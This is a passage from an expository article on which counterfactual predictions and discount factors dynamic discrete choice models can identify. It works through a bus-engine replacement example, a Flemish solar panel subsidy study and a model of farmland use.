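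Another experiment replaces the firm's entry cost with that of a second, more profitable market, where the true entry cost is 6. In the true model, this reduces the probability that an active firm stays when demand is medium from 81% to 37%. Setting the scrap value to zero in estimation gives a prediction of 67%, and setting the fixed cost to zero gives 0%. The researcher estimates both markets by the same method, but the errors in the two entry costs do not cancel because the markets also differ in their scrap values and fixed costs.

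### The relation between the payoffs of two actions

Infinitely many sets of payoffs fit the data, so an analyst cannot test a prediction against each one. Kalouptsidi and colleagues solved this problem by writing each set in terms of the payoffs of the reference action.

Let u_a, V and ln p_a now stand for whole columns of numbers, with one entry for each state. In this notation, the earlier equation for the value of every state is

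V = u_J + βQ_J V − ln p_J

Collecting the terms in V gives

V = (I − βQ_J)^(-1) (u_J − ln p_J)

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a column of payoffs by (I − βQ_J)^(-1) adds up what the chooser would get, with discounting, from taking action J forever. The same reasoning holds for any other action a:

u_a = (I − βQ_a)V + ln p_a

Substituting the expression for V into this line gives the relation:

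u_a = A_a u_J + b_a

A_a = (I − βQ_a)(I − βQ_J)^(-1)

b_a = ln p_a − A_a ln p_J

For a given β, the analyst can calculate A_a from the transition probabilities alone, and b_a from those and the choice probabilities. The only unknown on the right is u_J. For the two-state engine at β = 0.9, with replacing as the reference action, the relation is

u_keep(new) = 1.9 u_replace(new) − 0.9 u_replace(old) + 3.65

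u_keep(old) = 0.9 u_replace(new) + 0.1 u_replace(old) + 1.45

With u_replace(new) at 0, setting u_replace(old) to 0 or 1 gives back the payoffs of the two patient managers.

To predict behaviour after a change, the analyst applies the same relation to the new situation. Marking everything new with a tilde, and moving the payoffs to one side, gives

b̃_a(p̃) = ũ_a − Ã_a ũ_J

The right side determines the new choice probabilities p̃, because only one set of probabilities can produce a given b̃. The analyst replaces each ũ with its expression in terms of u_J. If u_J cancels out, every set of payoffs that fits the data gives the same prediction, so the prediction is identified. Otherwise, the prediction depends on the assumed reference payoff.

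This is the simplest form of Kalouptsidi and colleagues' main theorem. Their general condition is that the derivative of the new choice probabilities with respect to u_J is zero at every set of payoffs that fits the data. For most policies of practical interest, this reduces to a condition on transition probabilities, which researchers can check before estimating any payoffs.

The relation also implies that the data identify the difference in value between taking action a forever and taking action J forever. In the engine example, suppose both managers start with an old engine. For the manager without the trade-in, always keeping is worth 14.5 and always replacing is worth 0. For the manager with the trade-in, the values are 15.5 and 1. The difference is 14.5 for both. A policy's effect on choices is identified when the analyst can tell how the policy changes this difference without knowing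 the two values separately.

### Payoff changes of a known size, and the loss of an option

Suppose the analyst adds a known amount g_a(x) to the payoff of each action. The transition probabilities stay the same, so Ã_a equals A_a, and the right side of the test becomes

(A_a u_J + b_a + g_a) − A_a(u_J + g_J) = b_a + g_a − A_a g_J

The unknown u_J cancels, which is why the payment of 0.9 to entrants had the same predicted effect under all three sets of costs. The added amounts can vary by action and state, as with a scrappage subsidy that depends on the car's age, as long as the analyst can specify them without first estimating the model.

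Kalouptsidi and colleagues credit this result to Aguirregabiria (2010), who proved it for two actions and a finite number of periods. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014) and Norets and Tang (2014) extended it to an infinite horizon, and both also showed that the effects of new transition probabilities are generally not identified. Arcidiacono and Miller (2020) extended both results to any number of actions, to environments that change over time and to data covering only a few periods.

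In the two-state engine example, a permanent subsidy of 1 per replacement raises the replacement rate from 50% to 67.1% for old engines and from 10% to 18.5% for new ones. These rates are the same whether the original payoff from replacing an old engine is 0 or 1.

The effect of removing an action is also identified if the transition probabilities of the remaining actions do not change. The analyst chooses one of the remaining actions as the reference. The old relation between the remaining actions' payoffs still holds, so the right side of the test is b_a, and the payoff of the removed action no longer matters. Gilleskie (1998), for example, used a model of workers' medical care to predict what would happen if patients could not see a doctor in the first days of an illness. If removing the action also removes some states, the analyst must specify where people who would have reached those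 states now go. The effect is still identified if the removed states only indicated that the chooser had taken the removed action last period.

A third safe change multiplies the payoffs of all actions in all states by the same number. The right side of the test is then that number times b_a. Doubling both payoffs in the engine example raises the replacement rate for old engines to 57.5% and lowers the rate for new ones to 1.6%, with or without the trade-in. Few policies scale every payoff this way, but halving the size of the manager's taste shocks would have the same effect as doubling the payoffs.

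Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change any choice, so the analyst can predict choices without knowing the amount. Kalouptsidi and colleagues proved that no other linear change to payoffs has an effect on choices that is identified for all transition probabilities. For any other linear change, the analyst has to check against the data whether the effect is identified, and often it isn't.

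### Proportional changes and Rust's demand for engines

Doubling only the payoff of replacing an engine fails. The right side of the test becomes

(A_keep u_J + b_keep) − 2A_keep u_J = b_keep − A_keep u_J

and u_J is still there. If replacing an old engine originally paid 0, then doubling it adds nothing, and the manager goes on replacing 50% of old engines. If it paid 1, doubling it adds 1, and the replacement rate rises to 65.5%.

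Static models have this problem too. A myopic manager's log odds identify only the difference between two payoffs, so the size of a percentage change in either one is unknown. In a static model, the analyst can still predict the effect of scaling both payoffs by one factor for old engines and another for new ones, but in a dynamic model this generally fails because the payoffs in one state affect choices in the other. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that when every state has its own factor, the prediction is identified only if all actions lead to the same probabilities of each next state, in which case the choice has no dynamic consequences.

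Applied researchers often simulate percentage subsidies. Das, Roberts and Tybout (2007) did so for firms deciding whether to export, and others have done so for supermarkets and nursing homes. Many of these studies scale only one part of a payoff, so whether their predictions hold depends on what else the researchers assume about that part.

Rust used his model to predict how demand for replacement engines would change with their cost. This prediction is also not identified if the replacement cost depends on mileage, a case that Kalouptsidi and colleagues consider. A badly worn engine, for example, may take more labour to rebuild. If wages rise by 10%, the cost at each mileage then rises by 10% of an amount that the replacement records do not identify. Rust avoids this problem by assuming a single replacement cost, so his demand curve depends on that assumption.

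Stating the change in dollars does not avoid the difficulty, even though a dollar amount is known in advance. The model measures payoffs in units of the taste shocks, and Rust could convert these into dollars only through the actual replacement cost of $9,499. A $1,000 subsidy is then again a proportional change, of about 10.5% in the estimated replacement cost. The engine subsidy of 1 has an identified effect because its size is already in units of payoff.

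Researchers who study firms can better determine how much a dollar matters relative to the shocks, because they often observe variable profit in money. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki assume that something, such as market size, moves variable profit over a wide range but does not affect the entry cost, fixed cost or scrap value. The firm's response to these movements then identifies how much a dollar matters. It also identifies the distribution of the shocks, which the analyst otherwise has to assume.

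### Borrowed payoffs and new options

Economists also simulate giving one group the payoffs of another, as with the entry costs of the two markets above. Keane and Wolpin (2010) studied racial gaps in the labour market by replacing the characteristics of minority women in their model with those of white women. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the effect is not identified if the analyst replaces the payoffs of only some actions. If the analyst replaces the payoffs of all actions, the effect is identified when the two groups have the same transition probabilities, and otherwise only in special cases. The problem arises because the analyst normalises each group's payoffs separately. For example, if the true scrap values in two markets differ, setting both to zero does not make the estimated entry costs comparable.

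Adding an option is harder than removing one because nobody has chosen it yet. The analyst has to construct its payoff as a weighted average of existing payoffs, possibly plus a known amount, and its transition probabilities have to be an average of the existing ones with the same weights. A new maintenance contract that combined features of keeping and replacing an engine might meet these conditions, but a wholly new kind of bus would not.

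### New transition probabilities and a new discount factor

When a policy changes only how states evolve, the payoffs stay the same but A_a becomes Ã_a, and the right side of the test is

(A_a u_J + b_a) − Ã_a u_J = b_a + (A_a − Ã_a)u_J

For some possible reference payoffs, u_J does not cancel out unless the new matrix equals the old one. The better lubricant is an example, because it changes the value of keeping a new engine by an amount that depends on whether the company can sell an old one.

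Aguirregabiria and Suzuki use an example with land prices to show how misleading the result can be. Two groups of towns are identical except that land costs 10 on average in one and 9 in the other. For each unit increase in the land price, a firm's entry cost rises by 1 and its scrap value rises by 0.96, because it can sell the land again. A researcher who sets the scrap value to zero finds an entry cost that rises by only 0.04. The missing effect appears in the fixed cost, which seems to rise by 0.17 per unit when the true figure is 0.03.

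The researcher then predicts what would happen if the expensive towns had the land prices of the cheap ones. At any given current price, firms would expect lower prices later. They would enter less often, because land would soon be cheaper to buy and would resell for less. But the researcher's model omits the resale value and overstates the fixed cost, so in the model lower future prices benefit a firm already in the market. At a land price of 10, the researcher therefore predicts that the entry rate will rise from 5.3% to 7.3%, when it would actually fall.

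Averaged over all land prices, entry becomes more common because low prices are more common. The true entry rate rises from 7.1% to 10.4%, but the model predicts a rise to 15.1%. Although the model fits the original behaviour perfectly, it predicts the wrong direction of change in entry at a given land price and overstates the average increase.

Not every change in transition probabilities has this effect. In the entry example of Kalouptsidi and colleagues, a change in how demand fluctuates has the same predicted effect under all three sets of costs, because the researcher knows how demand affects variable profit and assumes that demand affects none of the unknown costs.

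Changing the discount factor also changes A_a, so the same objection applies. Conlon (2012) simulated the market for LCD televisions with consumers who had become myopic. If an analyst made the patient bus manager myopic and left the payoffs unchanged, the manager without the trade-in would replace 19% of old engines, and the manager with it 37%. Knowing the original β doesn't help, because a myopic manager's choices depend only on current payoffs, which the analyst never learned.

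The table collects the predictions for old engines, with β originally at 0.9.

| Change | Replacing an old engine paid 0 | Replacing an old engine paid 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Permanent subsidy of 1 per replacement | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| Both payoffs doubled | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| Payoff of replacing doubled | 50.0% | 65.5% |
| Better lubricant | 64.2% | 55.7% |
| β falls to 0 | 19.0% | 36.6% |

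### Why welfare needs more

Governments often want to know how much better off a policy makes people, as well as what they will do. In these models the natural measure is the change in V. If the policy leaves the transition probabilities of the reference action alone, the earlier formula for V gives

change in V = (I − βQ_J)^(-1) (ũ_J − u_J − ln p̃_J + ln p_J)

The analyst therefore needs both the new choice probabilities and the change in the reference payoff, ũ_J − u_J. When the subsidy is known, this change equals the subsidy. The permanent replacement subsidy is worth 3.9 to a manager with a new engine and 4.2 to one with an old engine, with or without the trade-in. In the entry example, the payment of 0.9 raises the firm's value by 4.5 to 5.5, depending on the state, under all three sets of costs.

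When every payoff doubles, the change in behaviour is identified but the change in welfare is not, because ũ_J − u_J equals u_J, which is unknown. The patient manager for whom replacing has a payoff of 0 and the one whose payoffs are all lower by 5 behave identically to each other, both before and after the doubling. Starting with a new engine, the first gains 18.1 from the change, while the second loses 31.9 because the 5 subtracted from each payoff also doubles. An analyst could therefore forecast both managers' replacement rates perfectly without knowing whether the change helped or harmed either of them.

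Kalouptsidi and colleagues conclude that identifying the change in behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for identifying the change in welfare. Both changes are identified when the counterfactual adds a known payment to payoffs.

### If the discount factor is unknown

All of these results take β as given. An analyst who knows neither β nor the reference payoff has to ask whether a prediction is also the same at every discount factor. The replacement subsidy, which passed the earlier test, now fails. Here are the predicted replacement rates for the three managers without a trade-in:

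| β | Permanent subsidy, old engines | Permanent subsidy, new engines | One-month surprise subsidy, old engines | One-month surprise subsidy, new engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 23.2% | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| 0.5 | 69.3% | 20.1% | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| 0.9 | 67.1% | 18.5% | 73.1% | 23.2% |

A myopic manager adds 1 to the payoff of replacing, so the log odds of replacing an old engine rise from 0 to 1 and the probability rises to 73.1%. A patient manager also considers that the subsidy will still be available next month. Someone who keeps an old engine now will probably replace it soon and collect the subsidy then, so the subsidy makes keeping more attractive too. At β = 0.9, the advantage of starting a month with a new engine instead of an old one falls from 1.61 to 1.29. After discounting, this offsets 0.29 of the subsidy, so the log odds rise by only 0.71.

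If a one-month subsidy comes as a surprise and the manager does not expect another, future values do not change and the log odds rise by exactly 1 for everyone. The analyst can predict this response from the original replacement rates without knowing β or the payoffs. If the manager suspects that the company will repeat the offer, future values change and the prediction again depends on β.

A prediction that fails the test can still be useful. As β rises from 0 to almost 1, the predicted replacement rate for old engines under the permanent subsidy falls from 73.1% to about 66.6%. That range may be narrow enough for a company deciding how many engines to order. Because the prediction varies with β, the company could also learn about the manager's patience by introducing the subsidy. If the payoffs otherwise stayed the same and the manager believed the subsidy was permanent, a replacement rate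 of 67% would point to a patient manager and one of 73% to a myopic one.

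## Solar panel adoption and changes that affect only the future

A replacement subsidy already in force changes the bus manager's current payoff and expected future payoffs, so the manager's response reflects both. A change that affects only the future is more informative about discounting, because a myopic decision-maker would ignore it. Such a test needs an exclusion restriction, the assumption that a variable that changes the expected future does not affect the current flow payoff.

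### A subsidy announced a month ahead

Suppose the bus company announces today that, starting next month, it will pay a permanent subsidy of 1 for every replacement. Assume that the manager believes this, and that the announcement does not alter what keeping or replacing an engine pays this month. The log odds of replacing an old engine today are

β[V(new) − V(old)] − u_keep(old)

where the values V are next month's. Before the announcement, V(new) − V(old) was 1.61 and the two terms cancelled, so the manager replaced half of the old engines. The subsidy raises V(old) by more than V(new), because the manager is likely to replace an old engine sooner. The advantage of starting next month with a new engine therefore shrinks, and with it the reason to replace one today.

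| β | V(new) − V(old) once the subsidy starts | Change in today's log odds of replacing | Old engines replaced today | New engines replaced today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 | 0 | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.24 | −0.18 | 45.4% | 8.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.29 | −0.29 | 42.9% | 7.7% |

The myopic manager behaves as before, while the patient managers delay some replacements to collect the subsidy. At β = 0.9, the managers with and without the trade-in respond identically, so the analyst doesn't need to know the reference payoff.

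The analyst doesn't even need to know how much the subsidy is worth to the manager. Apart from any trade-in payment, which the subsidy does not affect, V(new) − V(old) equals the logarithm of the replacement rate for old engines divided by the rate for new ones. Once the subsidy is in force, the patient manager replaces 67.1% of old engines and 18.5% of new ones. The logarithm is therefore 1.29, down 0.32 from 1.61. In the month of the announcement, the log odds of replacement fell by 0.29. Dividing 0.29 by 0.32 gives a β of 0.9.

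These effects are small. The company would have to observe about 1,500 old engines in the month of the announcement to tell a replacement rate of 45.4% from one of 42.9% with reasonable confidence, but Rust had only 104 buses. The calculation also depends on the manager trusting the company, because a patient manager who doubted that the subsidy would arrive would change little today and would look less patient than they are.

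### The Flemish solar programme

Flanders, the northern region of Belgium, ran a similar programme from 2006 to 2012. De Groote and Verboven (2018) used it to estimate how heavily households discount the future. The *American Economic Review* published their working paper, *Subsidies and Time Discounting in New Technology Adoption*, in 2019.

A household that installed solar panels paid for them upfront and received most of the subsidy later. For each megawatt-hour (MWh) the panels produced, it earned a Green Current Certificate, which the local grid operator had to buy at a guaranteed price. Both the price and the length of the guarantee depended on the installation date. These are some of the terms:

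| Date of installation | Price per certificate | Length of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2009 | €450 | 20 years |
| 2010 | €350 | 20 years |
| January to June 2011 | €330 | 20 years |
| January to March 2012 | €250 | 20 years |
| August to December 2012 | €90 | 10 years |

A popular 4-kilowatt system produces about 3.4 MWh a year. A household that installed one in 2009 could therefore expect about €1,530 a year for 20 years, and one that waited until late 2012 could expect about €306 a year for 10 years. Over that period, the system's purchase price fell from €21,700 to €8,800. Owners also saved on their electricity bills, and until the end of 2011 they could claim a tax credit.

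The government usually announced each cut a few months ahead and applied it only to new installations. Households rushed to install just before the cuts took effect. By the end of 2012, 220,464 households had panels, or 8.3% of the total.

### Why promised payments separate patience from liking panels

Some households may want solar panels for reasons that have little to do with money, such as concern about the climate. A high adoption rate could therefore mean that households are patient or simply that they like panels. But a household's liking for panels does not change when the government cuts the certificate price from €450 to €350. De Groote and Verboven write the total value of installing a system of a given size as, in essence,

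liking for that size − α × (upfront price − discounted future benefits)

where α is the effect of €1,000 on the total value, measured on the scale of the taste shocks. When the upfront price changes, the response identifies α. When the certificate price changes, the response identifies α multiplied by the weight that households put on the future payments. Comparing the two responses gives the discount factor.

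Installers may charge more when demand is high, which would make households look less sensitive to price than they are. De Groote and Verboven deal with this by using the price of Chinese solar modules, which affects installers' costs but should not directly affect households' demand for panels.

A household also has to decide when to install. Waiting might bring a lower price but also a less generous subsidy, and it is hard to know what households expected because the government revised the programme so often. De Groote and Verboven use Hotz and Miller's method to infer the value of waiting from next month's adoption rate. This lets them avoid modelling expectations in detail and assume only that households' forecasts were right on average.

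They estimate a monthly discount factor of 0.9884, which corresponds to a real interest rate of 15% a year, compared with a real market rate of about 3%. At 15%, a household would pay about 50 cents today for future benefits that are worth €1 at the market rate. The exact rate is uncertain, with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, but 3% is well outside the plausible range. Letting tastes differ across more than 9,000 neighbourhoods left the estimate at 15.0%, and adding a time trend and seasonal effects lowered it to 13.5%.

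In this model β determines how much households value both the promised payments and the chance to install later. When De Groote and Verboven estimated a separate monthly discount factor for each, they got 0.987 for the payments and 0.433 for the chance to install later. The second estimate is so imprecise that they could not reject that the two are equal. The evidence on patience thus comes mainly from how households weighed future payments against the upfront price, and the rush before each cut contributes little. A simpler model that ignores waiting gives nearly the same interest rate, 14.8%.

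### Impatience or mistrust

The estimate of 15% assumes that households expected to receive every payment. If they thought that the government would stop buying certificates at the guaranteed price after five years, the same behaviour would imply an interest rate close to the market's. Households that largely ignored any benefits after the panels had paid for themselves would also look this impatient. De Groote and Verboven conclude that either mistrust or myopia could explain the result. (They use "myopia" loosely, for undervaluing the future and not only for ignoring it.)

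The two explanations can even be observationally equivalent. A household that discounts at 3% a year but sees a 10% chance each year of permanently losing all the benefits of its panels values them almost the same as a fully trusting household that discounts at 15%. The exclusion restriction separates how much weight a household puts on the future from how much it likes panels, but it cannot determine how much of that weight reflects patience and how much reflects trust.

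Households would have had some reason for this mistrust. The government honoured the certificates, but De Groote, Gautier and Verboven (2024) report in *The political economy of financing climate policy* that new taxes on households with panels later helped to pay for Belgium's solar subsidies. From July 2015, Flemish owners had to pay a yearly grid fee of about €92 per kilowatt, or €368 for a 4-kilowatt system. Households might have foreseen this fee, but when De Groote and Verboven allowed for an earlier or higher expected fee, the estimated interest rate rose slightly. Fear of the fee therefore does not explain why the rate is so high.

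A shortage of cash could also make households prefer money now, although the paper gives some evidence against this. Mortgage rates were between 3.6% and 5.3%, and from 2009 to 2011 the government subsidised loans for green investments.

The policy conclusion does not depend on which explanation is right. The government could borrow at about 3% but was promising future payments to households that discounted them at 15%. If it had paid each household upfront what the household thought the certificates were worth, the total value of installing would have been the same in every month, and so would adoption. De Groote and Verboven estimate that this would have cost €1.87 billion instead of €3.79 billion. The €1.92 billion saved is more than €700 per household in Flanders. Most of these households had no panels but paid for the certificates through their electricity bills.

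The effect of other policies depends on which explanation is correct. A stronger legal guarantee for the certificates would encourage mistrustful households to install panels, but would not change the decisions of households that trusted the government and were impatient.

### Phone plans and sales bonuses

Another way to isolate the role of the future is to start with decisions it does not affect. Yao, Mela and colleagues (2012), in *Determining Consumers' Discount Rates with Field Studies*, first inferred mobile phone customers' payoffs from such decisions, and then used those payoffs to estimate the discount rate from decisions for which the future did matter. If a plan includes a monthly allowance, for example, a call early in the month leaves fewer minutes for later, but a call on the last day does not.

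Yao and colleagues estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.90, lower than the 0.995 researchers usually assume. A payment a year away keeps 77% of its value at 0.995 but only 0.4% at 0.90. Using 0.995 instead of their estimate made customers look 16% less sensitive to price, worsened the model's fit by 29% and led to pricing advice that would have missed 76% of the potential revenue gains.

Probably no one applies a discount factor of 0.90 a week to savings or a career. The Flemish estimate corresponds to about 0.997 a week. Abbring and Daljord cite a review which found that estimated discount factors vary substantially between groups and kinds of decision, so an estimate from phone calls may not apply to solar panels. Present bias could also make estimates differ between short and long delays.

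Chung, Steenburgh and Sudhir (2014) drew on the same idea to study salesforce pay, including year-end bonuses. A salesperson's effort in the last month shows how much they value the bonus when it is almost due. Given that value, their effort earlier in the year shows how much they discount a bonus that is still months away.

This approach assumes that payoffs stay the same over time, like the bus company's engine payoffs in November and December. Abbring and Daljord proved that, for discrete choices, comparing the last period with the one before it leaves at most one possible discount factor, provided the future matters differently in the two periods. If the earlier period is three periods from the end, up to three discount factors may fit the data.

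### Magnac and Thesmar's restriction on current values

For the many problems with no last period, Magnac and Thesmar's Proposition 4 gives a condition under which choices identify β. The condition uses the current value of an action, which compares taking that action now with taking the reference action now, assuming the reference action is taken next period either way.

Next period's value V is the value of taking the reference action then, plus the known correction m(x) = −ln p_J(x). Separating the correction from the rest gives

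ln p_a(x) − ln p_J(x) = U_a(x) + β[Q_a(x) − Q_J(x)]m

where U_a(x) is the current value of action a, Q_a(x) is the row of transition probabilities from state x, and m is the column of corrections.

Now suppose that the current value of action a is the same in two states, x₁ and x₂. Write R(x) for the log odds on the left, and let D measure how much more action a changes the chances of each next state from x₁ than from x₂:

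D = [Q_a(x₁) − Q_J(x₁)] − [Q_a(x₂) − Q_J(x₂)]

Subtracting the equation for x₂ from the one for x₁ removes the current values:

R(x₁) − R(x₂) = βDm

The observer knows everything here except β, so β is the difference in log odds divided by Dm. The only other requirement is that Dm is not zero, which Magnac and Thesmar call a rank condition. If several pairs of states meet the assumption, each pair gives a value of β, and these values should agree.

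Abbring and Daljord object that the assumption about current values is hard to interpret and hard to check. A current value includes the value of taking the reference action next period, which depends on β and on payoffs in later periods. An announcement that leaves this month's repair costs unchanged may therefore still change the current value. They add that applied researchers often cite Proposition 4 for an assumption it does not make. They quote a housing study by Bayer and colleagues (2016), which assumes that last year's neighbourhood amenities help residents predict future ones but do not affect what they enjoy now. This assumption restricts flow payoffs, so Proposition 4 does not cover it.

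### A restriction on flow payoffs

Abbring and Daljord start from the assumption that researchers like Bayer and colleagues actually want to make, which is that the flow payoff of action a is the same in two states:

u_a(x₁) = u_a(x₂)

They also set the payoff of the reference action to zero in every state. Any other constant would work equally well. If the payoff of the reference action varies across states, the analyst must know by how much.

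With a reference payoff of zero, the value of every state is V = (I − βQ_J)^(-1) m. The equal flow payoffs cancel when we subtract one state's log odds from the other's, which leaves

R(x₁) − R(x₂) = βDV = βD(I − βQ_J)^(-1) m

This is their moment condition, an equation that the true discount factor must satisfy. The left side is the observed difference in behaviour between the two states. The right side is the difference that a chooser with discount factor β would show, given how the future differs between the states. For each β that solves the equation, one set of payoffs fits the data and satisfies the restriction.

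The assumption can be quite plausible. Abbring and Daljord discuss Rossi's (2018) study of drivers who earn reward points when they buy petrol. Drivers presumably get the same use from a tank of petrol whether they are close to a reward or far from it. They bought more often as their points accumulated, which suggests they discounted the rewards.

### Why two discount factors can fit

Unlike Magnac and Thesmar's equation, the moment condition is nonlinear in β because V also depends on β. An impatient chooser facing a large difference in future value can respond as strongly as a patient chooser facing a small one, so the size of the response does not always show how patient the chooser is.

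Abbring and Daljord give an example with three states and two actions. People choose action a 50% of the time in state 1, 49% in state 2 and 10% in state 3. The difference in log odds between the first two states is 0.040. With the transition probabilities of the example, the moment condition becomes

0.040 = β × {0.25[V(2) − V(3)] − 0.65[V(1) − V(2)]}

Action a makes state 3, the worst state, more likely, but the increase is 25 percentage points smaller from state 1 than from state 2. This favours choosing the action in state 1. But the action often takes the chooser out of state 1, which is slightly better than state 2 and tends to last, so a patient chooser adds up this small advantage across many periods.

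| β | V(2) − V(3) | V(1) − V(2) | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.013 |
| 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.040 |
| 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.069 |
| 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.039 |
| 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.011 |

The right side rises to 0.069 and then falls, so it equals the observed 0.040 at two discount factors, about 0.34 and 0.95. An economist would probably prefer 0.95 if the periods were years, but both values fit the data equally well. Magnac and Thesmar's restriction makes the equation linear, so the same data give a single answer, 0.04/0.129 = 0.31. This answer is correct only if the current values are equal.

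In general, the moment condition leaves only a finite number of possible discount factors below any limit short of 1, as long as the two states differ in their log odds or Dm is not zero. The unrestricted model, by contrast, can fit the data with any β from 0 to just under 1. An analyst can find the solutions by calculating the right side of the moment condition over a grid of β values.

### When the answer is unique

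In a renewal problem, such as bus engine replacement, the reference action takes the chooser to the same next state whatever the current state. If its flow payoff is also the same in every state, then so is its total value. V then varies across states only through the known correction m, so DV equals Dm and the moment condition is linear in β. Under these conditions, the current value of an action differs from its flow payoff only by a constant, so Magnac and Thesmar's restriction is equivalent to Abbring and Daljord's.

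To see how this works, add a middle-aged state to the engine example. A new engine becomes middle-aged after a month's use and old after another, and the manager replaces 10% of new engines, 20% of middle-aged ones and 50% of old ones. Suppose that keeping a new engine and keeping a middle-aged one give the same flow payoff. The log odds of keeping are 2.20 for a new engine and 1.39 for a middle-aged one, a difference of 0.81. The manager who keeps a new engine will have a middle-aged one next month, while the manager who keeps a middle-aged engine will have an old one. A middle-aged engine is worth ln(0.50/0.20) = 0.92 more than an old one. Therefore

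β = 0.81/0.92 = 0.89

The answer is unique, but only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. If a middle-aged engine actually costs 0.2 more per month to run than a new one, then β is (0.81 − 0.2)/0.92, or about 0.67. If running costs account for the entire 0.81, β is 0 and the manager is myopic. Abbring and Daljord call this kind of restriction questionable for Zurcher's buses. β also depends on the reference payoff. If a dealer pays 0.05 for an old engine but nothing for a middle-aged one, β is 0.94.

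Optimal stopping problems, in which one action ends the decision problem, also have a unique discount factor β if stopping has the same value in every state. Firms' entry and exit decisions can have one too, even though a firm that leaves may return. Abbring and Daljord assume that market conditions do not depend on the firm's choices and that leaving costs and pays nothing. The value of being outside the market next year is then the same whether or not the firm operates now. β is identified if the flow payoff is equal under two market conditions, the two conditions imply different futures, and entry is costly. If entry is free, the firm can decide each year on that year's profit alone, so its decisions contain no information about β.

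Other problems can have a unique answer if the right side of the moment condition always rises with β. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, women decide whether to work, and working builds experience that later raises their pay. Novices and intermediate workers get the same flow payoff from working, but intermediate workers are closer to the higher pay and have experience to lose. Intermediate workers work 56% of the time and novices 44%, a difference that only a discount factor of 0.80 explains.

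### When the comparison says nothing about patience

The rank condition fails in the original two-state engine example. Whether the engine is new or old, keeping it leads to an old engine next month and replacing it leads to a new one. The choice has the same effect on the future in both states, so D is zero and β drops out of the comparison.

In the payoffs calculated earlier for the three managers without a trade-in, the payoff from keeping a new engine is 2.20 higher than from keeping an old one, whether β is 0, 0.5 or 0.9. Confirming this figure from the garage's books would therefore tell an analyst nothing about the manager's patience. If the analyst instead assumed that the two payoffs were equal, no discount factor could explain why the manager replaces old engines more often. The announced subsidy is informative about the manager's patience because it changes the future difference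 between keeping and replacing, while that month's payoffs stay the same.

The rank condition can also fail when the action has different effects on the next state. If people take the reference action equally often in every state, the correction m is the same everywhere and Dm is zero. With a constant reference payoff, all states are then equally valuable, so even a patient chooser has no reason to respond to differences in the next state.

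If the rank condition holds and people still do not respond, a discount factor of 0 fits the data and no other value close to 0 does. This is evidence for myopia, but Abbring and Daljord point out that a higher discount factor may also fit if the immediate and later effects on future value happen to cancel. The analyst therefore has to check the whole range of discount factors before concluding that the chooser ignores the future.

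### Restrictions that data can refute

Data on choices and states can refute an exclusion restriction, unlike the unrestricted model, which fits any such data. This is possible because the moment condition may have no solution for β between 0 and 1. In the three-state engine example, if the manager replaced only 5% of new engines instead of 10%, the calculation would give a β of 1.70. Something would then be wrong, most likely the assumption that new and middle-aged engines pay the same.

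A small change to Abbring and Daljord's three-state example is enough to leave no discount factor that fits the flow payoff restriction. If people choose action a 48% of the time in state 2 instead of 49%, the difference in log odds doubles to 0.080, but the right side of the moment condition now never exceeds about 0.045. Magnac and Thesmar's current value restriction still gives a discount factor of 0.72. In another example, the flow payoff restriction fits with a discount factor of 0.90 and the current value restriction does not fit, so researchers can sometimes use data to choose between the two.

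A restriction that passes this test may still be false. In the engine example with replacement rates of 10%, 20% and 50%, assuming equal payoffs gives a β of 0.89, a possible value, even if running costs rise with age. The analyst can't detect this mistake from the choices, so needs some other reason to believe the restriction.

Combining several restrictions can rule out more discount factors, since the true one must satisfy all of them. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, the first restriction allows 0.17 and 0.90 and the second allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. They then added sampling error too small to change any choice probability at two decimals. With this error, the first restriction allowed 0.16 and 0.91 and the second allowed 0.25 and 0.68, so no value satisfied both. For such cases, they recommend keeping every discount factor that comes close enough to satisfying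 both restrictions, which here left two ranges, 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.79 to 0.91.

Abbring and Daljord suggest estimating β from the moment condition first and then estimating the payoffs. Researchers who estimate both at once typically also assume a particular shape for the payoffs. That assumption can identify β on its own, as Rust's linear costs did, so it is unclear how much of the estimate comes from the exclusion restriction.

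## Farmland use and what assumptions about payoffs add

Most applied researchers assume a functional form for payoffs, if only because they have too little data to estimate a separate payoff for every action in every state. Such an assumption can keep some predictions from depending on the reference payoff, and it can narrow the range of possible discount factors. Farmland is a good example because a field's use last year affects the cost of planting it now, and sale prices of fields provide a check on the estimates.

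### When to plant crops

Scott (2013) modelled the yearly decision of US field owners to plant crops or leave the land in another use, such as pasture, hay or fallow. Kalouptsidi and colleagues re-estimated the model with data from 515 counties for 2010 to 2013 and from 132 counties for 2008 to 2013. Land use changes slowly. Owners replant about 85% of fields that had crops the year before. They return 27% to 43% of fields to crops after one year out of crops, depending on the year, but only 1.6% after two years or more.

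The state has two parts. One is the field's history k, the number of years since it last had crops (0, 1, or 2 and more). The other is market conditions w, such as crop prices and government policy. An owner's choice changes k but is too small to affect w. The flow payoff is

u_a(k, w) = f_a(k) + θZ_a(w)

Z_a(w) is the return per acre in dollars, which the researchers calculate from public data, and θ converts dollars into units of payoff. The fixed part f_a(k) covers everything else, mainly the cost of preparing the land. In the full model, it also varies with features of the field such as slope and soil. Under this formula, crop prices do not affect the cost of clearing a field, and a field's history does not change how much the return affects the payoff.

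The assumption is enough to identify θ for a given β. As in the entry and exit models, the data identify the difference in value between always planting and never planting. Since history and market conditions enter separately, that difference is

[F_crop(k) − F_other(k)] + θ[Z̄_crop(w) − Z̄_other(w)]

where F and Z̄ are the discounted sums of the fixed parts and of the expected returns. If we compare fields with the same history under two market conditions, the fixed parts cancel and θ is the only unknown. Proposition 7 of Kalouptsidi and colleagues proves a more general version, in which the effect of returns can differ between actions and histories. It requires at least three market conditions that change expected returns by enough.

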